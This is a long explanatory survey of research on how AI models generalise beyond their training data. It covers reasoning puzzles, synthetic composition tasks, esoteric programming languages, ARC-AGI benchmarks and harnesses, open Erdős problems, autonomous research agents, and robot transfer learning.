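*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the Tower of Hanoi test confuses solving a puzzle with writing out the solution. With 15 disks, the solution takes 32,767 moves, which can't fit into 64,000 tokens if each move needs at least two. When asked instead for a program that prints the moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and other models did very well in under 5,000 tokens. This trial was only preliminary, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled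 it.

Another objection concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat had no solution, so a score of zero on them is not evidence about reasoning.

These objections remove some of the evidence for a collapse, but not all of it. Accuracy also fell to zero on a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap places, which takes only 120 moves with ten checkers of each colour. Shojaee and colleagues also report that giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help, which suggests that part of the difficulty was carrying out the steps. A model that got 99.9% of its moves right would solve a ten-disk tower only 36% of the time. But such errors wouldn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter.

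In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues found a similar decline on mathematics problems from 40 templates. Four reasoning models scored close to 100% on the easiest level of each problem type and fell towards zero as difficulty rose, even though the solutions fitted within the models' limits. Some errors came from checking too much. Dziri (2025), in a summary of the work also titled *OMEGA*, reports that about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses had contained the right answer earlier. Both studies used models from the first months of 2025, so the difficulty at which they failed doesn't apply to current models.

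### Two operations on letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch in an artificial world called DataAlchemy, so that they knew exactly what was in the training data. Its data are strings of letters, and it has two basic operations:

- *rotation* moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR
- *shift* moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

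In one task, models apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate steps before the answer. On pairs of operations from the training data, they got 100% of complete responses exactly right. When trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, shift followed by shift, they got 0.01% right. The intermediate steps were all correct, but nearly all the final answers were wrong.

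The opposite happened when a model was trained on rotation and shift in one order and tested on them in the other. It got every answer right but all the steps wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could reuse answers it had already learned, another case of composition equivalence. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, a small-scale failure of length generalisation.

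Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also prove a bound based on total variation distance, but it allows any error rate for new pairs of operations.

The training set is too narrow to support such a broad conclusion. Its three pairs amount to only two different functions, because rotation and shift give the same result in either order. One of these functions leaves the text unchanged, since rotating a letter twice by 13 places returns it to where it started. The networks that learned to recombine parts in other experiments had trained on many more combinations. The test also paired shift with an operation it was never paired with in training, which is a known cause of failure. A model trained on ordinary text encounters a huge number of operations in many combinations, and DataAlchemy doesn't show what such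 a model learns from them.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on DataAlchemy data and found similar trends. The failures are therefore less likely to be limited to tiny networks. However, the fine-tuning data were just as narrow, so the larger models may have learned the same narrow rule.

Accuracy recovered quickly when about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data came from the previously unseen pair, which would be about 70 examples in a dataset of all 456,976 four-letter strings. The models could evidently represent the new function, and probably just had too little evidence about what the pair should do. But because they needed examples of the pair, this is adaptation rather than OOD generalisation.

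### A known collection of programs

Voigt and colleagues studied a less extreme case, with about 7 million arithmetic programs and a million of them in each training set. They chose the training programs in three ways. The *syntactic* set covers as many program structures as possible. The *semantic* set covers as many kinds of behaviour as possible, where behaviour means the shape of the graph that a program produces. The *diverse* set covers both. The table shows how often the models found a correct program on the first attempt.

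| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

Voigt and colleagues describe this as an improvement in out-of-distribution performance from about 10% to about 19%. That compares the diverse set with the semantic set, which did worst outside its own distribution. Compared with the syntactic set, the diverse set scored about 4 points higher on the diverse test and 6 points higher on the semantic test. The semantic set still did better on its own kind of problem, at 30.5%, so someone who knows what kind of problem to expect might prefer the less varied data.

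Unfamiliar program structures cut the models' success rate by over 30%, but unfamiliar behaviour left it unchanged at 13.1%. The models could produce a new curve from familiar pieces of code, but had more trouble writing a new kind of code. On the out-of-distribution tests, the problems they solved were closer to training examples than the ones they failed.

Larger models did better, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power. Voigt and colleagues see this as a fundamental bottleneck for transformers. But their largest model had only eight layers, and none of the models wrote a chain of thought, so the experiment can't show whether today's coding models have the same limit.

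### Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning?

Developers can extend what a pretrained model does in two main ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own solutions, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Sun and colleagues used a version called GRPO, which samples several solutions to each problem and gives solution i the score

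A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where r_i is its reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight solutions are right, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, whereas a worked solution can demonstrate a step that the model would never have tried.

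Sun and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, using 1,000 training problems at a time. They then tested three kinds of generalisation.

*Exploratory* generalisation means solving harder problems of a familiar type. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the levels of difficulty used in training and to 83% at higher ones. Dziri reports an average gain of 38 points on familiar problems and 19 on somewhat harder ones. But on the hardest problems about greatest common divisors, accuracy stayed at 3% even when training included every easier level.

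*Compositional* generalisation means combining two skills that the model practised separately. Training raised accuracy on a geometry skill from 13% to 69%, but problems that needed two skills together typically improved by less than 6 points, although some pairs of closely related skills gained 7.5 to 15 points. Some skills remained weak even by themselves. For example, accuracy at matching patterns in strings of letters rose only from 6% to 16%, and a model that hasn't learned a skill can't be expected to combine it with another.

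*Transformative* generalisation requires a different approach from the one that worked in training. For example, the training problems include cubic equations that a solver can crack by testing fractions as possible roots. This doesn't work for

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0,

which has no rational root. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic equation in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, which gives x ≈ 0.196. On problems like this, accuracy often remained at 0% after training. In one case it got worse: on problems about the rank of a matrix, accuracy rose by 56 points where the familiar method worked and fell from 70% to 40% where a different one was needed.

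The familiar method kept earning the reward, so the training did not favour a different one. Sun and colleagues suggest that new strategies may have to come from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. That is plausible, but their main experiments used small models and only reinforcement learning. Larger models have since solved some open mathematical problems, so the scores of 0% do not reflect a general limit on what language models can do.

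It is also unclear how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning is new ability. Dziri cites a study by Shao and colleagues in which Qwen models improved by more than 10 points even with random or incorrect rewards, apparently because training brought out skills they already had. Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models matched reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when given the same number of tokens for repeated attempts. The reasoning models did better on the newer AIME 2024 competition problems, and their lead was larger on the 2025 ones. This might mean that reasoning training helps more with harder problems, but people did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, so contamination of the older tests may partly explain the widening gap.

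None of these studies compares the two methods on the same model and problems, so they can't show which transfers better. They do suggest that the methods have different uses. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more reliable on problems it sometimes solves, including somewhat harder versions. Supervised fine-tuning can add something the model lacks, as DataAlchemy's few examples did, but someone has to know what is missing and supply it.

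### Unfamiliar programming languages

Researchers can use rare programming languages to test leading models on material that is scarce in their training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses 80 ordinary programming problems and five languages that people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid, Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything out of functions. About 685,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub are labelled Python, compared with about 2,000 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

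The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the rare languages, no model scored above 11.2%, although every prompt included the language's documentation. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models mostly wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, most of their programs didn't run.

These scores depended on how the models were allowed to work. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems in four of the languages to *agents*, models that can edit files and run programs. The agents could test their code as often as they liked and reuse it across problems, and they had three final submissions per problem. For comparison, the table's first row gives GPT-5.4's best result in the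 original study.

| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, original study | 0% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 as an agent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
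| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code, which Sharma and colleagues call *metaprogramming*. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. Python can keep track of named variables and reuse functions, while someone writing Brainfuck by hand has to remember what is in every memory cell.

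When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. This shows how much the agents gained by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. But 29 problems is still 36%, about six times GPT-5.4's best Brainfuck score in the original study. Repeated testing and a lasting workspace therefore seem to help even without Python. (The original study also tried feedback from running the code, but for at most five rounds per problem.)

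Describing the strategy to weaker agents barely helped. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the description, but 64 when it also received a small library of Python building blocks. With the library, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53, while Haiku 4.5 rose only from 4 to 7. The library contained no solutions, so the agents still had to combine the blocks.

The six agents scored within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real Python projects, but their averages over the four rare languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Agents with similar scores on a common language can therefore differ greatly in how well they adapt to an uncommon one.

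The later scores show that some models can work in a language for which they have little training data, if they have tools and time. The models may not be able to do so unaided, and the languages may not be entirely outside the training data. Brainfuck, for example, is rare but well known among programmers.

### Signs of unfamiliar input inside a model

It would be useful to know when a model is working on unfamiliar input before it gives a wrong answer. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for signs of this in a model's internal activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes the activity x with a long list of features z, most of which are zero:

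z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz.

Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping few features active. An unfamiliar input should activate more features than usual, have a larger reconstruction error, or both.

To test this on input that was certainly new, Suresh and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 25 million weights on simple stories without spelling mistakes. They then added one mistake to some of the words. The number of active features rose steadily with the share of misspelled words, by nearly 30% when every word contained a mistake. To measure how unfamiliar an input is, they combined the two signs in an *energy score*:

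F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ_i z_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i).

Here s is the typical reconstruction error on training data, and p_i is how often feature i is active there. Rare features add a lot to the score, and a feature that is active half the time adds nothing. The average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had mistakes. When 20% of the words had mistakes, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text, so you couldn't reliably tell the two apart from a single score.

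Larger models are also sensitive to spelling. When 5% of the words in the questions were misspelled, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. The number of active features in Llama rose with the number of mistakes, but Suresh and colleagues couldn't inspect the two OpenAI models. Raising the share of misspelled words from 5% to 75% lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by only another 6 points, so something besides the mistakes may have contributed to the first drop of 7.

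The score can help choose data for fine-tuning. The small GPT-2 model's loss was over 3% lower after training on the misspelled stories with the highest scores than after training on those with the lowest. Suresh and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama so that its features for error-filled speech transcripts resembled those for clean text. Its accuracy at answering questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But accuracy on clean text rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the improvement may have come from practice with the task.

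These experiments are more informative about how models handle unusual-looking text than about the limits of their reasoning. Spelling mistakes change how a text looks, but a long multiplication or a new combination of known operations may look ordinary. Feature counts and accuracy also changed together on average as the mistakes increased, but this doesn't establish that the score can predict which questions a model will get wrong.

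## Can networks pick up tasks that are new by design?

The coding agents that solved nearly every Brainfuck problem started with little knowledge of the language and improved by testing their own programs. Most benchmarks miss this flexibility because they measure what a system can do and not how quickly it learned to do it. A program with enough practice games or built-in rules can become very good at chess and still be unable to play draughts. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) instead proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

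Chollet defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. Leaving out some weights and averages, each task contributes

G / (P + E).

G is the *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the task's solution that is missing from the best solution to the training situations. P is the share that the system had before learning, and E is the relevant information it took from experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with G = 0.6, and both start with P = 0.1. If one needs E = 0.2 and the other E = 0.5, their scores are 2 and 1.

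The formula measures information by the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that program. Outsiders also rarely know what a language model was trained on, so they can't estimate its P and E even roughly.

Others question Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The definition also gives no credit for knowledge itself, so someone who just needs a task done may reasonably prefer a well-trained system to one that Chollet would call intelligent.

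### New levels of a familiar game

Researchers used to test most game-playing networks on the games the networks had trained on, often on the same levels. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin and a program generates as many levels as needed. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable with 16,000.

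The group's next benchmark, Procgen, had 16 such games. Agents typically needed to train on 500 to 1,000 levels of a game before they could handle new ones, and in some games they needed about 10,000 to do as well on new levels as on training levels. These tests were in-distribution, since the same program generated both sets of levels. Langosco and colleagues later tested a shift in CoinRun, where the coin had always been at the far end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, agents often ignored it and ran to the end, a shortcut that had worked in training.

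### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is the set of grid puzzles that the small recursive networks attempted. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the solver has to produce the missing output for a new input. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells, but this invented puzzle uses grids with a single row, where 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colours.

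| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 3 0 0 3 0 0 | 0 3 3 3 3 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 5 0 5 0 0 2 0 | 5 5 5 0 0 2 0 |
| Test | 6 0 0 8 0 8 0 | ? |

The first example fits the rule "fill the gap between coloured cells". The second rules this out, because the gap between 5 and 2 stays empty. The remaining rule is to fill gaps between cells of the same colour, which gives 6 0 0 8 8 8 0. The puzzles assume only basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry, so that knowledge of facts or language doesn't help.

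The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5% using *test-time training*, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples of the puzzle it is about to solve. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that need more steps of reasoning. People spend about 300 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 had solved more than half of ARC-AGI-1, but in May 2025 it solved only 3.0% of ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for the model of that name.

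### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or, in some games, also select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In a maze game, for example, the player has to discover which object it controls, what the guards do and what counts as winning, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

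The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes several precautions against memorisation. Only 25 of the benchmark's games are public, and the private ones are harder and use mostly different mechanics. To check that two games were distinct, the designers asked whether one program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate solutions.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, it earns

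(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap for unusually short solutions. With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 earns 25%. One that takes 50 earns 4%, and ARC Prize stops the run at that point. Later levels count for more, so an agent that completes only the first three of five levels at human speed gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% for the game. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count.

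ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the test was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. With different software around it, Astra scored 99.9%.

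### What a harness adds

That software is called a *harness*. It passes the game's frames to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. The official harness let GPT-5.6 Sol see its earlier moves and brief notes, but deleted its private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out much of the game again on each turn.

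OpenAI kept the private reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, summarised them, which is called *compaction*. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI made these measurements itself, but ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes of its choice, while the Provider Adapter harness adds the two memory features. The table shows the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

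| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

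The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. But human testers don't forget their reasoning after each move, so the Provider Adapter is probably a better test of whether Astra can learn a new game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the test, but he rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

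An early experiment shows why he makes this distinction. Researchers developed harnesses using three public games, then tried them on other games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The benefit of a hand-built strategy evidently depends on how well it fits the game.

### Flexibility, practice or search?

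Scores might have risen because models have become better at learning new things in general, but developers could also have trained them on similar puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are vulnerable to this because a program can check the answers. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. The private puzzles would still be new, but the model would have trained on many puzzles close to them, much as CLIP had trained on sketches before it was tested on them.

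The ARC Prize Foundation believes that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was trained on ARC material, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This is good evidence of such training, but it doesn't show how much the training raised the model's score.

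ARC-AGI-3 makes such preparation harder but can't exclude it. Developers first saw sample games in a July 2025 preview, over a year before Astra's release, and could have generated their own. Opus 5 solved 90.4% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the puzzles did not fully carry over to the games, though its low score may partly reflect the Standard harness and the penalty for extra moves. As on ARC-AGI-3, scores on ARC-AGI-2 started very low and then rose fast. Targeted practice would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would rapid general progress.

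Models could also be spending more computation on each problem. On ARC-AGI-2, higher scores came with higher costs. In 2025, the winning competition entry scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, while ARC Prize measured 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20. A system that repeatedly refined its answers reached 54% at about $30. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost by a factor of more than 1,000, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of efficiency in Chollet's sense.

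Blind trial and error is a poor explanation for Astra's results on the games. The designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, and extra moves lower the score. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also recorded objects, rules and plans in its own compact notation, which suggests that it was working out how each game behaved.

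The amount of computation still matters, because a model can consider many moves before making one. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. But with the Provider Adapter, more reasoning per move hardly changed the results, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. That run cost more than the best one, so the model may have done some of its reasoning in its visible notes.

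The evidence therefore supports a limited kind of flexibility. Astra can learn the rules of unfamiliar grid games in fewer moves than people typically need, which makes it far more flexible than the CoinRun agents, which trained on thousands of levels. This doesn't show that Astra is more intelligent than people by Chollet's definition, because counting moves leaves out everything the model learned in training. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike much of the real world.

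### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems partly avoid contamination, since no complete solution exists for a model to have memorised. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

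One of the conjectures concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any such set of n numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with 72 hours and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved the conjecture about subset sums, but at a cost of $405. (The researchers didn't yet know Astra's prices and had accidentally allowed it nearly twice the intended budget, so they excluded this result.)

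Further attempts with larger budgets and other settings brought the number of conjectures Astra had solved to five, at a cost of over $220,000. It solved one in all six attempts and another in all four, but all 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. Its successes therefore seem to depend more on the problem than on luck.

The score of 2 out of 68 probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are different tasks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the conjectures by 29 October 2026, many through a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Those solutions weren't held to the benchmark's fixed budget, so they don't amount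 to a higher score.

These solutions are strong evidence that models can produce correct mathematics that wasn't in their training data. It is harder to judge how new the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell whether this has happened. The models also received problems that someone else had chosen and stated precisely, along with a program that could check whether an answer was correct.

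### Research without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed that help. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and processors for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

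The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers only had to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The research was much weaker. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable ideas, often close to those in the original papers, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent. In the paper on distribution shift, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't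 work and concluded that no such signal would.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and had their own views on how to answer the questions. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software on one of the papers failed in similar ways, so the problem wasn't specific to Opus 4.8. But newer models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. They also point out that nobody knows how much of AI development requires open-ended research of this kind rather than improving a known score.

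The agents could have their drafts reviewed by another AI. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, such as hand-picked data. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to design a different experiment.

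## Do robot skills carry over to new places, objects and bodies?

An AI agent that works on a computer can usually retry a failed task easily, but a robot that drops a glass has to continue with broken glass on the floor. Robots also face several changes at once, because a new kitchen brings new objects, lighting and cupboard handles, and a new robot has different arms.

### Why transfer is harder for robots

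Language and image models learn from material already on the web, but there is no comparable store of robot movements. Most robot data come from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes this as slow, costly and limited by the number of robots. The data also tend to cover few tasks and places.

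Errors also accumulate. Suppose a robot that imitates people has a 0.1% chance of making a wrong move at each of 100 steps. If it always recovered at once, it would make 0.1 wrong moves per attempt on average. But a wrong move can leave the robot in a position that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it is more likely to go wrong again. If every move after the first mistake is also wrong, the average rises to about 5. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the average number of wrong moves can grow with the square of the number of steps.

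Contact causes a third difficulty. A camera can't directly measure the friction, weight and pressure that determine whether a grip holds. A full carton of milk may look the same as an empty one, for example, and the gripper often hides the spot where it touches the object.

### Practice in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of virtual robots at once, which gets around the shortage of data. But its friction, lighting and motors never quite match the real ones, so moving a trained network to a real robot is itself a distribution shift. *Domain randomisation* deals with this by randomly varying the simulation's colours, weights and friction during training. This widens the training distribution in the hope that it will include real conditions.

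In 2017, Tobin and colleagues showed that this could work for vision. They trained a network only on simulated images with random textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to requested positions. The real hand managed a median of 13 turns in a row before failing, compared with zero when it was trained without randomisation.

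In 2019, OpenAI used the same kind of hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Training began in a single simulated environment and widened the range of each property, such as the size of the cube, whenever the network did well. The network trained for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulation. The hand succeeded in six of ten attempts when the cube needed 15 rotations, but in only two of ten when it needed 26, the hardest case.

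The hand also coped with some disturbances that the simulation didn't include, such as a rubber glove or two fingers tied together. But a standard algorithm chose the rotations, and the network only had to carry them out. The cube also contained sensors that reported the angles of its faces. The experiment showed that a skill could carry over from simulation to reality after an enormous amount of practice with one object. Teaching the hand to fold a towel would have meant starting again with a simulation of cloth.

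### From images and instructions to movement

Many researchers now start with a model that already knows something about objects and language. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe one that the US start-up Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. It works in a repeating cycle:

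1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables".
2. A vision-language model with about 4 billion weights, pretrained on images and text, processes these inputs.
3. A smaller network with 860 million weights, the *action expert*, uses the result to plan the next 50 movements, which take one second on most of the company's robots.
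4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, and the model then makes a new plan from new images.

The action expert uses a technique called *flow matching*. It starts with random numbers a and improves them in five steps:

a ← a + 0.2 · v(a, images, instruction).

In training, the network receives mixtures of random numbers and movements that a person demonstrated, and learns the direction v from the random numbers to the demonstrated movements. If the random value for a joint is −2 degrees and the right position is 8 degrees, v should be 10, and five steps of 2 degrees turn the random value into the right one.

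Starting from random numbers helps when there are several good ways to move. If half the demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would knock the cup over. Starting from different random numbers can instead lead the network to one route or the other.

Pretraining is supposed to help robots handle unfamiliar objects. The robot data may not include a mango, but the vision-language model was probably trained on many pictures of mangoes. That training doesn't cover how hard to squeeze one.

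### Cleaning unfamiliar homes

Researchers had mostly tested vision-language-action (VLA) models in the rooms where they collected the training data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model in three homes that it had never trained in. Robots with two arms and a wheeled base had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The model first generated a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements to carry it out.

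Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently at these tasks in all three homes. The score measures progress, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50%. The average score can therefore be high even if the robot rarely finishes the job.

Black and colleagues had only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks and web images with captions or questions. When they left out the data from other robots, the robot performed considerably worse. Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to its performance on household tasks, but it became much worse at picking out kinds of object that weren't in the robot data.

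They also varied the number of places in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104, and tested the resulting models in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Each model trained on the same number of unique samples, so the comparison measures the effect of the variety of places rather than the amount of data. Performance generally improved with more places. The model trained on 104 places did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms.

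This result means that the remaining failures had little to do with the rooms being new. But it depended on the rest of the training data, and models trained without that data did significantly worse even if they had trained in the test rooms. The tasks were familiar, so the experiment tested transfer to new places and objects but not to new tasks.

### The air fryer

π0.7 was meant to go further. Its training data include failed attempts and recordings of earlier models, which would normally teach a robot bad habits. To prevent this, Ai and colleagues labelled the recordings with their speed, their quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and whether the robot had made a mistake. In use, the prompt always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. It can also include a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which a separate image generator produces.

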